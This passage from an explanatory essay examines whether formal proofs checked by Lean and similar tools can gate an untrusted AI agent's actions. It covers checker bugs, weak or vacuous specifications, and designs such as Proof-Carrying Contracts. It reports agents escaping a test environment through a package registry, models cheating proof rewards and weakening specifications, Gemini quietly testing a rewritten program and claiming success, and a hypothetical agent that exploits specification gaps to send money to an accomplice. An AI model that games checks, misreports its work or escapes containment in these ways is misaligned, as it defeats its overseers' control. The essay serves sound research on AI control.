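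A proof about source code also doesn't cover whatever the code runs on. The memory error that OpenAI's models found was in Lean's *runtime*, the software that manages memory for programs written in Lean. A checker that follows every rule of the logic could still give a wrong verdict if its memory became corrupted. Lean also uses a library called GMP for arithmetic on large numbers, and older versions of GMP give wrong answers in rare cases. Lean's official Linux downloads used an old version until August, according to the Lean Language Reference. Checkers that don't use GMP would catch any false proof that depended on those errors.

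Candle goes further than the Lean projects here. It is a version of HOL Light, an older proof assistant, and its developers, who include Kumar, proved it correct down to the machine code that the processor runs. Users therefore no longer have to trust that it is free of compiler and runtime errors of this kind, but they still have to trust the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same places in memory so often that bits in neighbouring places flip, which could change a checker's result even if its code has been proved correct.

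### Simpler logics

HOL Light was a practical choice for such a proof because its logic is simple. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for a large family of data types, and it also handles structures, several levels of types and fast arithmetic on large numbers. Much of the trouble in 2026 came from the data types. Four of the 12 changes in the 10 August release involved them, as did the exploits that OpenAI's agent built from the cache. Rocq's kernel supports even more features than Lean's, including a system of modules, which may partly explain why Stérin's search found so many bugs there.

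Metamath is at the other extreme. Its checker does little more than substitute expressions into earlier statements and compare the results, so it can be very short. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one with 300 lines. Bugs are far easier to find in a program that short. But this checker is written in Python, and the standard Python interpreter has hundreds of thousands of lines of its own. An owner who wanted the whole trusted base to be small would need to rewrite the checker in a language closer to the hardware, or prove it correct down to the machine code, as with Candle.

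A simple logic usually makes proofs longer, since they have to spell out each built-in rule that the logic lacks. HOL Light partly avoids this problem because it checks each step as the user goes along and doesn't need to keep the proof afterwards. A gate can't do the same, because it needs a certificate that the agent can hand over.

Breitner's lean-inductive-models tries to combine the two approaches. It translates Lean's complicated data types into simpler constructions, which exposes mistakes in the built-in rules. It caught both exploits that came from the cache. In the Arena, where it is listed as ind-models, it rejects all 97 invalid proofs and accepts all 150 valid ones, and it takes only slightly longer than the official kernel on Mathlib. So at least for Lean, a good part of the safety of a simpler logic seems to require little extra checking time.

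### What 97 invalid proofs can show

Version 4.35.0 of the official kernel also rejects all 97 of the Arena's invalid proofs. Fifteen of the 36 checkers do, including nanoda and lean4lean. Another 12 accept none but decline some because they don't support a feature, crash or run out of time. For a gate, declining an invalid proof is as good as rejecting it. These 12 include con-leche and con-ron, which each decline three proofs, and a checker written in the typesetting language TeX, which declines 17.

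The other nine checkers each accept at least one invalid proof. The worst, a Fortran version of a checker called nanoclo, accepts six. Six of the nine checkers accept the same invalid proof, which tests a rule for nested data types. These six include two pairs with closely related names, so they may have only four separate origins. Even so, programs by different people failed on the same input far more often than we would expect if their faults were independent.

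A perfect score is only limited evidence that a checker would reject other invalid proofs. Several of the invalid proofs in the tests appear to reproduce the flaws from July and August, so the official kernel's score mainly confirms that the repairs work. The tests are also public, so developers can correct their checkers until they pass. Even if the 97 were a random sample of all possible attacks, a checker that failed on 3 per cent of attacks would have about a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting all 97. An agent trying to get an invalid proof accepted wouldn't choose its attacks at random.

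### Do kernels become correct under attack?

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues that kernels get closer to being correct as people attack them. A kernel is a small program with a narrow job, so it can contain only a limited number of flaws. When someone reports one, developers can fix it and add a test that stops it from coming back. They can also add checks that block many flaws at once. Until August, for example, Lean's kernel generated certain rules for each data type and installed them without rechecking them. It now rechecks them, so a mistake anywhere in the code that generates these rules is less likely to make Lean accept a false theorem.

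The events of summer 2026 fit this view fairly well. The developers repaired the reported bugs within hours or days, and the official kernel now has more safeguards than before the attacks. But repairs can be incomplete. When the developers corrected the test for propositions, another file still contained a copy of the old version, which they had to correct separately. Developers also change kernels for other reasons, such as to make them faster, and new code can introduce new flaws.

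De Moura's argument also depends on who finds each flaw first. Stérin, Hulin, Selsam and the others reported the flaws they found, but an untrusted agent might hide one until it had a payment worth stealing. If a kernel has five flaws left and friendly testers have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one before the agent does, the chance that they find all five first is only 59 per cent. If the testers and the agent are equally good, that chance is 3 per cent. An owner would do better to let the testers finish before the agent can submit anything, and to give them models at least as capable as the agent.

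In September 2026, two people who work on formal verification bet 256 dollars on whether someone would, within a year, publish an AI-written Lean proof that passes Comparator, attracts the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, and takes at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement. Both expect that AI systems will find more soundness bugs and that some will cheat, but they disagree about whether experts will catch the cheating quickly.

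The person betting that such a proof will appear has a background in cybersecurity. He points out that AI companies reward models for proofs that Lean accepts, and that models trained with such rewards regularly cheat. He adds that it's unclear whether OpenAI's models found the Lean bugs because someone asked them to look or while trying to cheat in training.

His opponent writes the kind of Lean code that a cheat would have to abuse. He expects experts to win because they can inspect a suspicious proof in many ways, and most tricks get past only one of them. The faulty data type in the Collatz file, for example, causes an error as soon as someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code. Reviewers, including AI models, easily saw that the file contained a cheat. He is more worried about a small trick inside a very large proof. AI systems now write proofs of 13 million lines, so this seems the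 most likely way for him to lose.

The sceptic about undetected cheating may well be right about famous theorems, but the experts' skill wouldn't help a gate much. People examined the Collatz file closely because a disproof of the conjecture would have been sensational. A proof that a payment of 120 leaves at least 300 in the account would surprise nobody, and nobody has 48 hours to spend on each of a thousand payments a day. The owner could keep every accepted proof and check it again whenever someone repairs a checker, but this would reveal cheating only after the money had left the account.

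## What a proved statement leaves out

If the owner's checker has no bugs and its axioms are consistent, any safety statement it accepts is true. The owner can still lose money, because the statement is about a description of the account, and that description may be wrong or incomplete.

The account holds 500, at least 300 must remain, and the bank charges a fee of at most 5. If the agent asks to send 195 to an accomplice, it can easily prove that at least 300 will remain, and the gate makes the payment. The owner wanted to pay only genuine bills, but the specification covers just the balance.

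Paying even a genuine bill of 120 can do damage if the world model is wrong. Suppose the model leaves out the owner's second account at the same bank, and the bank covers overdrafts on that account from the first. The second account holds 20 when a charge of 150 arrives, so the bank moves 130 from the first account to cover the rest. The first account ends at 245 even though the proof is valid.

A statement can also be *vacuous*, meaning that it is true only because its assumptions can never all hold. Suppose that whoever entered the range of possible fees swapped its two ends. For a payment of 400, the gate then writes this obligation:

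for every fee, if 5 ≤ fee and fee ≤ 0, then 500 − 400 − fee ≥ 300.

No fee is both at least 5 and at most 0, so no fee can make the statement false. The agent only has to prove that 5 is greater than 0 for the gate to allow a payment of any size.

### Four conditions

Kang and Kim list four conditions that must all hold before a proof of safety guarantees that the deployed system is safe:

1. The verifier is sound, so it accepts only real proofs.
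2. The theory is consistent.
3. The definitions are adequate, so the formal statement expresses what people mean by safety.
4. The model matches the deployed system, which can do nothing that the model can't.

The safety proof itself establishes none of these. Further proofs can help with the verifier, as they did for Candle, but they help less with consistency, because a consistency proof relies on a stronger theory.

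No proof can show that a definition means what its author had in mind, because the author's intention isn't a formal object. Proofs can still expose mistakes. The owner could require a proof that the assumptions hold in at least one case, and some gates do this automatically. This check would have caught the swapped range, because nobody could have given an example of a fee within it. The owner could also try to prove something the specification ought to imply, such as that money goes only to known suppliers. The payment of 195 to an accomplice is a counterexample, so the attempt would fail and reveal the gap. These tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thinks to test for.

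Whether the model matches the real system is an empirical question. Kang and Kim point out that within the formal system, the link between a symbol and a machine is itself a definition, so no derivation can show that it is wrong. People have to compare the model with the machine. In July 2026, agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment. The tests were designed as if a package registry were only a channel for downloading software, but the agents found that they could also make it send requests from its own server. A safety proof based on the same model of the registry would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

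Engineers can narrow this gap by modelling more of the machine, such as the compiler and the processor as well as the program. The LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that this makes the proved statement much longer, so people have more to read and more places to miss an error. The post also describes Rowhammer, the attack that flips bits in neighbouring memory, as an attack on people's understanding of the chip. Engineers still have to rely on observation to justify the lowest layer of the model, however many layers they add.

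### Bugs around a verified program

The compression library lean-zip shows where bugs can turn up when the proofs are good. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library with a Claude agent. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation so the agent wouldn't give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent ran *fuzzers*, programs that feed a target huge numbers of unusual or damaged inputs and watch for crashes. In about 19 hours and 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs outside that code.

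One bug was in Lean's runtime. When a program requested n bytes, the runtime added 24 for its own records. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped round to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes, but the program could write far more. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size listed for its contents could trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then.

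The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads a ZIP file's headers, and nobody had proved anything about that part. That code used the size given in the file without checking it, so a tiny file that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

This is a good result for verification, since the bugs were outside what the proofs covered. But fuzzers mostly find crashes, and they wouldn't reveal a specification that is too weak. The round-trip theorem is quite weak by itself. A library that returned data unchanged, both when compressing and when decompressing, would satisfy it without saving any space. Lean-zip does compress data, but an agent doing as little as possible could have met that specification with two trivial functions.

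Researchers have found weak specifications in serious projects too. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports that the tool IronSpec found ten specification bugs in six systems verified in the language Dafny. Each bug let an incorrect program pass verification. In another verified system, researchers used a small patch to disable the protection against duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed. In a payment system, that protection keeps the same bill from going out twice.

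### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Mathematics provides larger samples, because people have translated thousands of problems into formal statements to test AI provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks and got 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a machine-checkable certificate of a defect.

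These totals are not error rates. The audit covered 13 overlapping versions of the benchmarks, with about 10,300 problems in all, so it could count the same defect several times. Most of the findings are warnings about risky patterns. Half of the certified findings concern axioms in one benchmark's files that a prover might cite instead of proving anything. Still, the audit shows that defects are common enough to matter and that some are of the kinds that would endanger a gate.

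One problem assumed that N was the smallest period of a repeating sequence. Under the formal definition, 0 also counted as a period, so the assumption could never hold, and a prover could derive any conclusion from it. Other defects came from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. If the owner's rule were only that the balance must not fall below zero, and the specification used natural numbers, a payment of 800 from an account with 500 would result in a balance of 0 and pass.

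Flawed statements can also be too hard to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two AI provers 20 problems that were unprovable as written, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In a gate, statements that are too hard to prove would only block safe actions, whereas statements that are too easy would let harmful actions through.

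In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu examined proofs and statements separately. All 635 proofs, from two AI provers, passed an audit of the kernel's verdict and the axioms used. But 15.2 per cent of the formal statements in one set were rated poor matches for the original problems, based on an automated measure of text similarity. Text similarity is weak evidence about any particular statement, though the overall rate is close to one that experts found by hand.

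Careful people make these mistakes as well. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 formal statements that people wrote and reviewed by hand. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found errors in 11 of them. In another seven cases, the original Annals paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections of this kind by October 2026.

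AI agents can produce empty statements in bulk. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents translated a verified C compiler into Lean in six weeks. An audit found 1,091 statements that the agents had reduced to "True", which is trivial to prove and conveys nothing. *ProofVMM* (2026) reports that the kernel accepted 21 theorems in a contribution to a mathematics project, but none of them supported the main claim, which still rested on something unproved.

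Since a gate writes the obligation itself, 21 irrelevant theorems would not help an agent, and neither would a substitution like the one in the LessWrong post. In that case, an early version of Google's Gemini was asked to write a test for a deliberately flawed sorting program. Gemini wrote a correct version of the program, tested that instead and reported success.

The protection is lost if the agent also writes the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) notes that verification then shows only that the program meets the specification the model chose, and that models do weaken specifications in practice, so its training setup fixes the specification beforehand. *AxDafny* (2026) does the same when it evaluates AI-written code, and checks that the model hasn't altered the specification or used a vacuous shortcut.

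### How agent power returns

Let A be the set of actions that meet the specification according to the world model, and H the set of actions that would really harm the owner. The dangerous actions are those in

A ∩ H.

As with a checker's acceptance set, a more powerful agent doesn't enlarge this set but can find more of what it contains.

Something like this has already happened in mathematics, without any sign of bad intent. People have translated many of Paul Erdős's hundreds of open problems into Lean. Aristotle, an AI prover built by Harmonic, proved a formal version of Problem 124 that was weaker than what Erdős had intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody had noticed the mistake in the translation until Aristotle found a trivial proof. A prover that searches for any acceptable proof will tend to find an easy one first, and a badly translated problem is often easier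 than the original.

An agent with aims of its own will deliberately look for such gaps. Suppose the gate also handles loan applications. Borrowing 10,000 in the owner's name raises the balance to 10,500, so it meets the specification. The agent can then send 10,000 to an accomplice and pay the fee of 5, which leaves 495. Both actions come with valid proofs, but the owner now owes the bank 10,000.

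How often this happens depends on how the agent chooses. Suppose one in a million permitted plans is harmful. An agent that picks permitted plans at random will choose a harmful one about once in a million times. But an agent that compares all the permitted plans and picks the one it gains most from will choose the harmful plan every time if that plan benefits it most.

A participant in an online debate about provably safe AI made the same point about bridges. Design rules reliably produce sound bridges, but the engineers who follow them also want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse, and only had to obey the rules, would look for a weakness that the rules don't cover. The long record of safe bridges is therefore little evidence that requiring a proof that the design follows the rules would stop a hostile designer from building an unsafe bridge.

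Adding more checkers doesn't help here. Ten perfect checkers will all accept the loan, because its proof is correct. A developer also can't use a test to determine whether something is a gap, because that depends on what the owner wanted.

The owner can use powerful AI too. The audits of the Annals statements found errors that human reviewers had missed, and the owner could ask a similar system for actions that meet the specification but look harmful. People can usually judge a concrete example, and the owner would see the problem at once if shown the loan of 10,000. Reviewing the suggestions takes time, though. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, it detected 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were correct.

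### The sceptics' case

Wentworth, who objected to the slogan that verification is easier than generation, also argues that writing a specification is usually about as hard in practice as writing the program. He considers this the fundamental reason hardly anyone uses formal verification. There are clear exceptions, such as lean-zip, whose round-trip theorem fits in a few lines while the code behind it is far longer. But the theorem is short partly because it omits much of what users expect from a compression library, and a specification that covered all of it would be much longer.

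Andrew Dickson has made the fullest case against using formal verification to rule out physical and social harms. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that any model of the physical world will be a rough approximation of it. The engineers behind the Perseverance Mars lander verified that its software would run correctly, but they had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the program. Many harms also depend on details that nobody can measure, such as the exact state of a human body when a virus enters it. Dickson therefore doesn't expect provably safe DNA synthesisers, drones that provably never hurt anyone, or chatbots that provably never misinform.

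Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a developer of software-testing tools, is just as doubtful about formalising biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that a formal account of what DNA does would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He noted that researchers don't know the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA.

### Models that allow for ignorance

Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, answered these criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a *sound over-approximation*, which includes everything that could really happen, even if it also includes much that couldn't. For example, the rule that the fee is between 0 and 5 holds without anyone knowing the fee.

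The owner could treat the unknown second account in the same way, by assuming that up to 130 might leave the main account at any time. The largest payment m that the gate would allow then follows from

500 − m − 5 − 130 ≥ 300,

which gives m ≤ 65. This would have prevented the balance of 245, but the gate would also have refused the bill of 120. If the owner allowed for unexpected withdrawals of any size, the gate would refuse every payment. A commenter on Ammann's reply thinks this is the usual outcome, and calls it "risible" to claim that models of the real world can be both sound and useful. That seems too sweeping, as engineers often work with safety margins, but the margin has to cover what a powerful agent might cause as well as ordinary bad luck.

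Ammann also rejects the choice between certainty and mere estimates, because a proof can establish an upper limit on a probability, for example that the chance of a machine overheating is at most 1 per cent. Dickson replies to this kind of argument that 1 per cent is far too high for a machine that might make a pathogen. An agent that can affect the odds creates a further difficulty. Suppose large charges reach the second account on only 1 per cent of days. An agent that knows the dates can make its payment on one of those days. Ammann's models can allow for this by giving such a quantity a range instead of a probability, so that the proof has to cover the worst case.

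A monitor could also compare the real system with the model's predictions and switch to a simple backup when they disagree. The proof then only has to show that the backup can recover from any state the agent could bring about in the next few steps. Because the guarantee depends on the model, it is worth continuing to test the model, although the same commenter objects that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The greater weakness is that some harm is irreversible. A monitor would detect the balance of 245 and could stop the next payment, but only after the money for the last one had been sent.

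### Which domains are narrow enough?

Nobody can simulate a whole body to find out how ill a virus would make someone, so Ammann suggests asking a more cautious question, whether the virus can infect people at all. To show that it can't, it may be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and it covers only one kind of harm, since a DNA sequence can encode a poison without producing a virus. Ammann says current methods can't yet carry out the wider plan.

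Omohundro's simpler answer to Dickson is that a biosafety board could approve a list of DNA sequences, and the proof would show that the synthesiser makes nothing else. This specification is exact, and a program can easily check a sequence against the list. He says he and Tegmark never proposed that a machine should work out which sequences are harmful. People still have to decide what belongs on the list, but they can do so in advance.

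Neither approach would make a chatbot safe. A commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Ammann largely concedes the point by describing guaranteed safe AI as a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and a better fit for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains. An owner who needs protection from persuasion would have to keep the agent from talking to people freely.

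The two sides come closest to agreeing about software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified programs, though not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Ammann thinks verified software could end the contest between those who fix security holes and those who exploit them. The results for lean-zip make this hope reasonable for the code that proofs cover. A program is also easier to model than a biological virus, because people designed programming languages to have exact rules.

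A proof about one program may not protect the others it communicates with. An agent's program could send a series of ordinary-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in another company's database. To rule this out in general, the specification would have to describe every system on the internet, including its undiscovered faults. The owner can instead limit the program to a few approved servers and a few fixed kinds of request. That restriction is easy to state and prove, but the agent can then do less, and the owner still has to trust those servers to handle the requests safely.

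## Designs that require a proof for each action

A rule such as "pay only approved suppliers" needs software that enforces it while the agent works. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a detailed design for such software. It applies Necula's proof-carrying code to an agent's individual actions, so every call to a tool, such as a payment or a booking, must come with a proof that it respects an agreed contract. A gate called the Airlock checks the proof and makes the call itself. The agent doesn't have to prove its whole plan safe, so it can change its next call after seeing the result of the last one.

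### What the contract describes

The gate can only write an obligation if the contract describes the agent's situation formally. The main parts of that description are:

- The *state* s records what matters to the contract, such as balances, bookings, messages sent and the time.
- The *constraint* C is the condition that the state must satisfy at every moment. A state that satisfies it is *compliant*.
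- A *tool* is a routine that does something, such as paying a bill, together with a *transition model*, D(i, s, s′). The model lists every state s′ that may occur during a call with input i that starts in state s.
- The *view*, View(s), is the part of the state that the agent can see.

For the bank account, the state is the balance b and the constraint is b ≥ 300. The transition model for a payment of m allows the balance to be b until the bank acts, and anything from b − m − 5 to b − m afterwards. A transition model must include every state that can occur during the call, including those caused by other people, but it may also include states that never occur in practice.

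### The obligation

The agent knows only the view v, so it has to prove the call safe in every state that it can't rule out. For a tool T with input i, the obligation is:

for every compliant state s with View(s) = v, while the contract is running,

- some s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and
- every s′ that satisfies D(i, s, s′) also satisfies C(s′).

Hiding information from the agent therefore limits what it can do. If the view shows that the balance is exactly 500, the agent can prove that a payment of up to 195 is safe. If the view shows only that the balance is at least 450, the proof must also hold for a balance of 450, so the limit falls to 145.

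The condition that at least one outcome exists, called *enabledness*, makes the gate refuse calls that the transition model doesn't cover. Suppose the bank documents only domestic transfers, so the model lists no outcomes for a foreign one. The claim that every listed outcome keeps the balance above 300 is then vacuously true, and the agent could prove it for a foreign transfer of any size.

Designers can also use enabledness to attach conditions to a tool. For example, to release a fee only after the work is finished, they can specify that the payment tool has no outcomes in states where the work is unfinished. The agent then can't prove enabledness without proving that the work is finished. Enabledness doesn't guarantee that a call will finish, because the listed outcomes include states in the middle of a call.

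### The gate's loop

Between the agent's calls, the gate runs a routine called the *control step*. It can wait briefly, correct the state, or close the contract, for example by refunding the client at a deadline. It also starts the contract, but may do so only in a compliant state. People prove beforehand that the control step maintains the constraint, so it needs no new proof each time it runs.

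Once the contract has started, the loop works as follows:

1. The gate reads the state and publishes a numbered view.
2. The agent sends a request that names a tool, an input, the view it relied on and a number n, and includes a proof. The number n is how many control steps may pass between that view and the call.
3. The gate confirms that the contract allows this tool and input, and that it has made no other call for the agent since it published the view.
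4. The gate writes the obligation itself and starts the checker as a separate process.
5. While the checker works, the gate keeps running the control step and publishing new views.
6. If the checker accepts the proof and no more than n control steps have passed, the gate makes the call. Otherwise it doesn't make the call, and the agent can correct the proof or try something else.

An accepted proof allows only one call, so the agent can't use a proof about one payment of 120 to make two.

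In step 4, the gate writes the obligation directly in the language of Lean's kernel. If the agent's file could affect how Lean interprets the obligation, new notation could turn "the balance stays at or above 300" into the statement "True". The kernel would then correctly accept a proof that shows nothing about the balance. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which AI agents used such changes of notation to cheat a system that collected Lean proofs.

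### When the world changes during checking

Finding and checking a proof takes time, and the state may change before the gate can make the call. The state can't be frozen, because prices move and bills keep growing. The gate therefore requires proof of a *delayed obligation*, which states that the call is safe in every state reachable within n control steps from any compliant state that fits the view.

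One of the paper's examples is an agent that runs cloud computing jobs within a budget. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the jobs cost at most 2 euros a minute, and shutting them down takes up to 5 minutes. The constraint has to keep enough money for the shutdown:

bill + 2 · 5 ≤ 1,000.

If each control step lasts a minute, it can wait only when the bill is at most 988 euros, because the jobs will cost another 2 euros before it can act again. At 989 euros it has to start the shutdown, and the final bill is then at most 999 euros.

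Now suppose the bill stands at 800 and the agent wants to buy a dataset for 100, in a call that takes up to a minute. If n control steps pass first, the agent has to prove that

800 + 2n + 2 + 100 + 10 ≤ 1,000,

which holds for n up to 44. The agent and the checker have 44 control steps to finish their work. If they need 50, the request expires. By then the bill may have reached 900, and no proof can justify the purchase any more. A larger n gives the agent more time, but it also makes the obligation harder to satisfy.

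### A travel contract

The main example in the paper is a contract between a family and a travel agency. The agency's AI agent has to book hotels for three nights and obtain a visa. These rules apply throughout:

- Spending commitments, including fees, total at most 2,000 euros.
- Only the consulate receives the passport.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

No formula can determine whether a hotel is good enough, so the family and the agency agree on an "expert", an AI model that uses a fixed prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. The gate also holds a 300-euro fee for the agency.

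The agent first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere for 260 euros, because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The expert hasn't rated it. The call could therefore book a hotel without a rating of 7 or more, so the obligation is false and the gate blocks the call. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same answer, because the gate stores the first one. The obligation remains false, although the price is well within the budget.

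The agent next asks about the Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8, and requests a booking for the first night at up to 900 euros. The proof only has to cover two cases during this call. Either nothing has happened yet, or the state contains the new booking and a commitment of 900 euros. In both cases, spending is at most 2,000 euros, the passport has not been sent anywhere, and every booked hotel has a high enough rating. The checker accepts the proof, and the gate makes the booking, which leaves 1,100 euros for the other two nights.

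The gate didn't need to detect the commission to block the first booking. It also blocks the action when a malicious email persuades the agent to send the passport to another address, and when the agent claims its fee before the visa arrives. Once the agent can prove that the bookings and the visa are in place, the gate pays the 300 euros without the family's approval.

The proof about the Aurora shows that the expert gave it an 8, which doesn't guarantee that the family will like it. Ciliberto and colleagues note that a hotel could write its description to win a good rating. They suggest testing experts on such cases and limiting repeated attempts. The formal goal also doesn't require the three hotels to be in the same city.

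### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem is that the constraint holds at every moment from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The argument is by induction. The control step starts the contract in a compliant state. Every later operation is either another control step, which people have proved safe, or a call with an accepted proof. The delayed obligation covers the state in which the call actually starts, and the transition model covers everything that can happen during the call. The constraint therefore holds throughout the call, and the next operation starts in a compliant state.

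The full guarantee, for the real world and for every agent, needs seven assumptions:

1. *Sound checking*: the checker accepts only proofs of true statements.
2. *Coverage*: the transition models include every state that can occur.
3. *Control*: the control step starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps the constraint.
4. *Execution integrity*: the gate follows its program, and it makes exactly the call that the proof was about.
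5. *Fidelity*: the state remains a correct description of the world.
6. *Adequacy*: if the constraint holds and the description is correct, the world is safe in the sense that the parties specified.
7. *Isolation*: the agent can affect the world only through calls that the gate makes for it.

The list doesn't include short proofs, a strong enough logic or checking that takes little compute. A gate that refused every request would satisfy the theorem, provided the control step worked correctly.

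Engineers can establish some of these assumptions by design. To keep the record of spending correct, the gate writes each commitment into a ledger before it requests a card with that limit from the payment company. If the connection then fails, the ledger still includes the 900 euros. The amount charged to each card is at most the card's limit, which is at most the amount recorded for it in the ledger. Since the ledger's total never exceeds 2,000 euros, neither do the total charges. This argument relies on the payment company never charging more than a card's limit and never accepting a charge without a card. If the company tolerates small overruns, the ledger has to include them. The bound still holds if late charges arrive after the contract closes.

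Isolating the agent makes the transition models manageable. If the agent had its own password to the account, the models would have to include anything it might do with that password during any call, including emptying the account, so nobody could prove any call safe. Ciliberto and colleagues propose running the agent in a sandbox without network access, except to the company that hosts its model if the contract allows that.

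They correctly emphasise that none of the theorem's assumptions depends on the agent, so people can assess the system once and use it with any agent as long as the assumptions hold. If an assumption is false, the theorem guarantees nothing, and the damage depends on how powerful the agent is, as it does with a bug in the kernel. Isolation has the same weakness, since a stronger agent is more likely to find a way out of the sandbox.

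The form of the obligation can also make a failure worse. Suppose an unexpected charge takes the balance to 245, and the view shows this. No compliant state fits that view, so any claim about every compliant state that fits it is vacuously true, and the agent can easily prove the obligation for any payment. This can't happen while the seven assumptions hold, because the real state is then always compliant. To limit the damage if an assumption fails, the owner should program the gate to stop accepting calls as soon as a reading breaks the constraint. This check is simple for a minimum balance, but some constraints are too complex for a program to test.

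### What Lean has checked

The paper comes with code for an implementation and a Lean formalization of its definitions and proofs. Lean's check makes a mistake in the theorem's logic unlikely, but it can't confirm that a payment company respects its limits or that a particular sandbox is secure.

Ciliberto and colleagues report no measurements of agents working under such a contract, and the proofs in their travel example are schematic. They leave it to later work to test whether people can write contracts that capture what they want, whether agents find the proofs before their requests expire, and how much useful work the agents complete. They add that these tests must count completed tasks as well as violations, because a gate that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

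### Letting a solver decide

Two designs from May 2026 don't require the agent to find proofs. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent describes its action in a fixed format, and a simple program translates the description into logic. A solver called Z3 then looks for values that satisfy the current state, the action and the safety rules together. The gate lets the action run if Z3 finds such values and blocks it if Z3 shows that none exist. The design is called Executable Proof-Constrained Actions, but the gate doesn't rely on any proof from the agent.

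Finding consistent values shows that a safe outcome is *possible*. It doesn't show that every outcome is safe. Suppose the agent wants to pay 196 from the account with 500, and the fee can be anything from 0 to 5. The solver looks for a fee and a new balance such that

new balance = 500 − 196 − fee and new balance ≥ 300.

A fee of 0 gives a balance of 304, so the solver reports success and the payment goes ahead. If the bank then charges 5, the balance falls to 299.

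Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each action has exactly one result in each state. If the solver is given the whole state and the fee is always 5, the only possible balance is 299, and the solver correctly blocks the payment. Their proof that the system stays safe depends on this assumption, which real banks, websites and hotels don't satisfy. The solver must also be given every relevant fact. One of their rules allows only agents with a privilege level of at least 10 to change a spending limit. If the agent's current level were missing from the input, the solver could satisfy the rule by setting the level to 10.

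Two separate solver checks would fix the test. One would check that the action has at least one outcome, and the other that no outcome breaks a rule. The gate would run the action only if both checks passed. Proof-Carrying Contracts requires the same two conditions, but has the agent prove them instead of using a solver.

The original test does handle contradictions more cautiously. If someone swaps the two ends of the fee range, no values are consistent, so the solver blocks every payment, whereas the vacuous obligation described earlier would allow them all.

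In the main experiment, agents tried to move more than 500 out of an account, either by splitting the sum into smaller transfers or by changing the limit. The solver made the right decision every time with five language models. A sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs. A simple rule system that checked each transfer separately was right half the time with four of the five models. An AI judge's accuracy ranged from 43 to 100 per cent. In a second test, an agent spent 12 rounds trying to take confidential data from an internal network to the internet. It read the data, but the rules then barred it from the internet, and it eventually gave up.

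Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations of the mechanism. A perfect result isn't surprising, because both ways of moving the money break a rule that the researchers had given the solver. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds on average, compared with about 15 seconds for the AI judge, but the solver's time excludes the rest of the system. The results show that checking simple rules this way is fast, but not how well the translation would work for a wider range of actions, which the researchers regard as an open problem.

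### One proof for the whole boundary

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove once that the software between the model and the world satisfies a policy, so individual actions need no proof. This software offers the model a fixed list of action types. In the verification language Dafny, they represent the model as a procedure with no code, which may return any action of these types. Dafny then has to confirm that the software satisfies the policy for every such action, so the result doesn't depend on how clever or hostile the model is.

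For the bank account, the software could accept a payment of m only if m + 5 is at most the balance minus 300. One proof would show that every payment passing this test leaves at least 300 in the account, provided that nothing else changes the balance. The agent would only have to request a payment of 120, and the software would do one comparison.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. Their policy allows the agent to read files only inside its workspace, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. The proof uses formal descriptions of the policy and of how the framework handles actions to show that every step the framework can take corresponds to a step the policy permits. Dafny then translates the verified code into Python.

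People still have to trust the policy, Dafny and its compiler, and the code that turns the model's output into one of the listed actions. Every effect on the world also has to pass through the verified software, as isolation requires too. The formal description leaves out the timing of parallel processes, side channels and hardware faults, so Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox.

The choice of actions matters just as much. If one item on the list is "run any command on this computer", the proof establishes very little about what that command may do. A short list of narrow actions gives a strong guarantee, but it also limits what the agent can do for its owner.

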